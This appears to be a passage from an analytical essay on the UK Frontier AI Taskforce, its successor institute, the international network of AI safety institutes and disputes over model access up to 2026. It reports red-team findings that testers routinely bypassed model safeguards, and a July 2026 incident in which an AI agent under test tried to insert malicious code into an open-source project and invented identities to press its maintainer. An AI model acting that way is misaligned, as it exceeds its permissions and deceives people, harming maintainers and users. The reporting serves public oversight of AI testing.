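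The US now describes its membership in more national terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American centre's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The US still has considerable influence over the network's written work. The best-practice document builds most notably on a NIST draft and refers readers to that draft throughout.

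### What came from the taskforce

The taskforce gave the network an early example of the kind of body it connects and helped put government testing on the agenda at Bletchley. The British government has claimed a larger role. In its *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, Donelan said other nations had followed Britain's "call to arms" by establishing institutes. NIST credits the American centre with founding the network.

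From the records, the taskforce's influence on the network seems more modest. The Seoul signatories cited the Bletchley summit and its testing session, but not the taskforce, which had closed more than six months earlier. The US then convened the members and chaired their first meeting. Britain's later position in the network owes more to the UK institute than to the taskforce. CFG expected the institute to lead because of its early start, funding and staff. Some AI companies told CFG they worked with it because it did the best work, not because it came first.

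The network also left out much of what made the taskforce distinctive. The taskforce wanted early access to the most capable models and brought in security officials to study the most serious risks. The network has mainly run public benchmarks on models that were already available. This is much easier for ten governments to do together, but they learn less about the newest systems.

### Criticisms and replies

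CSIS warned in 2024 that the Seoul Statement had set no specific goals or ways of working, and urged members to finish a few projects well. The priorities agreed in San Francisco and the 2026 guidance partly address these concerns. However, the guidance took 20 months and does not yet cover agents, which members were already testing in 2025.

Members also have very unequal budgets. CSIS put the UK institute's at about £50 million a year, when most others had around $10 million. Their legal roles differ too. The EU AI Office enforces the law, which CFG thought could make it harder to win companies' trust. CSIS also noted that institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. Using public models avoids most of these difficulties but leaves out the systems governments know least about.

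CSIS proposed that institutes specialise to deal with their unequal capacity. The British, American and Singaporean institutes could take on more responsibility while newer members contributed particular expertise, with roles changing as they matured. The joint tests have worked roughly this way. Kenya, for example, labelled Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks in the third.

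Adan and colleagues show that specialisation has a drawback. The leading institutes ran the models and built the scoring tools in every exercise, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada's case suggests that national income is not the only reason, and it is unclear from the records whether either country chose its role. The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, yet the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the tools. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of a test. That would make joint tests slower to organise, but without it, specialisation could leave smaller institutes permanently dependent on larger ones.

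CSIS was also concerned about the institutes duplicating one another's work and that of bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization. Some repetition is worthwhile. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes found the scoring errors only because three of them ran the same test. In the later exercises, members divided most of the work and repeated selected parts under different conditions.

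The network's limited membership is the hardest criticism to answer. Kenya is the only African member, and the network tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute among its members. China is also absent, although one of the 16 companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit was Chinese. The American aim of countering authoritarian influence makes Chinese membership unlikely. Outsiders can use the published guidance but have no vote on its content. CSIS favoured admitting countries that could show a minimum of expertise and working with others through existing international organisations, though it recognised that a small group can agree and act more quickly.

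## How commentators judged its short life and results

The taskforce existed for just over six months, so most commentators on its results were judging the UK institute it became. Their verdicts apply to the taskforce only where the institute relied on what the taskforce left it, mainly a team of researchers and the companies' promise to let the government test their models.

### Verdicts up to mid-2024

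The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee came closest to reviewing the taskforce while it existed. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, appeared before its inquiry into large language models on 12 September 2023. His first progress report had come out five days earlier.

The taskforce had already closed when the House of Lords committee published its conclusions in February 2024. The committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It wanted more effort on the technology's opportunities and on near-term security and societal risks, and warned that Britain could otherwise depend on foreign companies for a critical technology. In *The House of Lords Communications and Digital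 Committee publishes its report*, Antoniou (2024) describes the complaint as being about a "disproportionate emphasis on AI safety".

The peers also worried about regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) recommended stronger governance and transparency measures at both DSIT and the new institute. These objections concern the government's priorities and safeguards, not how well the taskforce did its chosen job. The warning about foreign companies has held up best, given what happened to model access in 2026.

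In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the UK institute for assembling an "impressive and growing" team and for shaping international discussion of AI safety, Research Professional News reported. The taskforce deserves part of that praise, because it had recruited most of the expertise the institute had at the start of the year. The committee was much less happy about the institute's access to models.

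### The favourable case

The case for the taskforce is that it brought scarce experts into government within months and the government kept them. The institute has since survived two changes of prime minister and the abolition of its host department, while its American counterpart changed its name and mission within five months of a new president taking office.

The UK institute's testing record is the main evidence that the experts were worth having. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them (Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1) before their public launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Two people familiar with the Gemini test told the magazine that it had found no significant new risks. In joint tests of a version of Claude, the British and American institutes found that it beat every other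 model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that they could routinely get around its safeguards.

Later results have been more alarming, which makes the testing look more useful. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours.

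Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests and attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. The vulnerability figure comes from the annual report of DSIT, the institute's own department, so it is not an outside assessment. The recruitment claim is easier to confirm. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many had given up pay packages worth millions.

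How much of this can be credited to the taskforce is a matter of judgement. It hired Leung, who helped build the institute's research programme, and gave its successor a head start of several months. But it closed before any of these tests, and most of the people who ran them probably arrived later.

### The critical case

Wählisch makes the central criticism, that the institute can show a model is dangerous but cannot make the company strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or submit to another test. He wants Germany to settle in advance which authority can demand corrective action and when officials must tell the public. The British government never gave the taskforce such a procedure, and the taskforce's successor still lacks one.

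There is also little public evidence that the testing has made models safer. In early 2025 TIME concluded that the institute had yet to prove it could make them safer, partly because it often did not publish its results or disclose whether companies had acted on them. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, has since told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team raises and then report back. His account is encouraging, but he is one of the testers, and outsiders cannot check it while the institute keeps much of its research private.

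The institute is itself cautious about what its tests can establish. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that they could not rule out every risk. Nearly two years later, in November 2026, the institute said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

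Dependence on the companies may also discourage criticism. Wählisch argues that an institute that criticizes a developer too harshly could lose access to its next model, while the developer can advertise that a government tested its product without revealing the findings. Irving partly conceded this when he told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

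Personal ties add to the concern about capture. Hogarth dealt with his own conflict by selling a stake in Anthropic that would since have risen enormously in value. Clifford, the vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to ministers, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Her complaint was about ARIA and does not show that Clifford favoured any company in 2023. It does suggest that governments recruiting from such a small field need firm rules for people who leave as well as for those who join.

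The complaint that Britain concentrates on extreme risks has changed since 2024. The Lords committee had asked for more work on both security and societal risks, and the institute's renaming in February 2025 met only the security half of that request. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new focus on security included crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The change also brought a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that the most advanced models could themselves threaten national security because of their cyber vulnerabilities. The UK institute's work is still somewhat broader than its critics suggest. One of its studies found that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

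In July 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Wählisch credits the staff with finding the problem, disclosing it and setting out to change their practices, but he thinks such bodies should face the same scrutiny they apply to companies.

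MPs have had difficulty carrying out that scrutiny. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director in September that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July.

### Replies on secrecy and powers

The institute says its secrecy protects security and companies' intellectual property. These are good reasons to withhold the details of a test involving biological weapons, or of a flaw that a company has not yet fixed, but weaker reasons to withhold whether the company acted. The institute could probably publish how many serious problems it had reported, and how many of them the developers had fixed, without helping an attacker or revealing a trade secret.

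Defenders justify the lack of powers by building on Sunak's argument that governments must understand AI before they regulate it. Ilott and Leung wrote that evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene", and Leung told TIME that only governments could legitimately make such decisions for the public.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a historical version of this argument in October 2026. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with just four inspectors. The comparison supports building up expertise first, but the UK institute, unlike the factory inspectors, has no law to enforce.

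Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A year earlier, a question in Parliament had raised the idea of giving the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This leaves a gap for the most advanced models, whose risks may arise before anyone uses them for a particular purpose.

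MPs have since tried to combine the two positions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute's "invaluable work" and lists ten gaps in the law around it. Ministers have no statutory right to access models and no power to halt a deployment, and companies do not have to report incidents. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable, with advice from experts. On this view, the taskforce was a sensible first step, and governments failed by adding no powers in the three years after it closed.

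### Model access from 2023 to 2026

The taskforce's voluntary approach is best judged by the model access it obtained, because it could do little of its intended work without that access. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let the taskforce test their latest models before release. According to TIME, this made Britain the first country with such an agreement. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

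Nobody had settled what this access meant. The companies could hand over a model's weights, the files that make up a trained model, which would let officials study its inner workings. They could install the model on secure government computers, where officials could test it with classified information. Or they could provide a link to a model on their own servers, which might let the companies watch the tests.

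The government strained relations with the AI companies by asking for their model weights. The companies considered the weights their most valuable property and feared that other governments would demand them too. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

The two sides then compromised on privacy. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make testers identify themselves, since some researchers feared that a company that saw the tests could train its model to pass them. In return, the testers agreed not to enter classified information. They would ask about a harmless virus, for example, assuming that a model able to give detailed advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one.

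This arrangement was workable and made the later tests possible, but it also showed how weak the government's bargaining position was. Irving told TIME that some experiments could still only be done inside the companies, and that the institute would ask for model weights again if it needed them.

By May 2024 the Commons science committee had expressed "major concern" that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reported that the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the Bletchley summit had produced an agreement to submit new models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Secrecy made it hard to check whether developers were honouring the agreement. Google had already launched Gemini Ultra by then, but the public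 did not learn that the institute had tested it before release until TIME reported it in January 2025.

In 2026 the American government became the main obstacle. In June, two months after the institute tested Claude Mythos, President Trump imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Coleman and Lawrence write that the controls restricted British access for three weeks and cut off the institute too.

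In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, initially releasing it only to American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

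The administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report of the 11th that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is short, but a pre-release test is sometimes useful for only a few weeks.

The taskforce's bargain depended on companies' goodwill, and it now also depends on the US government's consent. A British law could address the first problem more easily than the second. It might require developers to submit models before selling them in the UK, but it could not override American export controls. Most leading developers are also outside British jurisdiction, as *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges.

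Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to bargain for access, for example by offering American companies sites and power for data centres on favourable terms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather reduce the institute's reliance on early access by having it support British companies that test AI and research ways of verifying what AI developers and agents are doing. Both proposals depend on the expertise the taskforce began to build, which has lasted longer than the promise Sunak obtained.

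### The AI Taskforce of 2026

The AI Taskforce that Burnham's government created in July 2026 shares several features with the 2023 unit. Vallance, the chair, reports directly to the prime minister, as Hogarth did. Ilott, who ran the first taskforce as director, leads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung advises it on security and is also vice-chair of the UK institute, according to the Cabinet Office's September announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

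The appointments suggest that ministers value people who worked in the first taskforce, but they are weaker evidence of what ministers think of the taskforce itself. In its launch announcement, the UK government cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model and did not mention the Frontier AI Taskforce. It claimed that AI would be at the centre of government "for the first time", although Hogarth had also answered to a prime minister. Coleman and Lawrence, however, count the Frontier AI Taskforce as an earlier attempt to apply the vaccine model to AI.

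The new body focuses on growth and public services, which makes it closer to the plans of April 2023 than to what the first taskforce became. Its creation is a sign of approval for a way of organising government, with an outside chair and a direct line to the prime minister. Ministers' decision to keep the institute as a separate body is a better sign that they approved of the first taskforce's safety work.

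Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week and transferred responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the AI Taskforce. In October, the institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT.

The move could give the institute more influence over decisions, but the rest of AI policy is now split across departments. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that the business department took over AI adoption and emerging technologies, while the culture department received the government's AI incubator. Although Narayan is the minister for AI, Ball questions how much of this he will oversee day to day.
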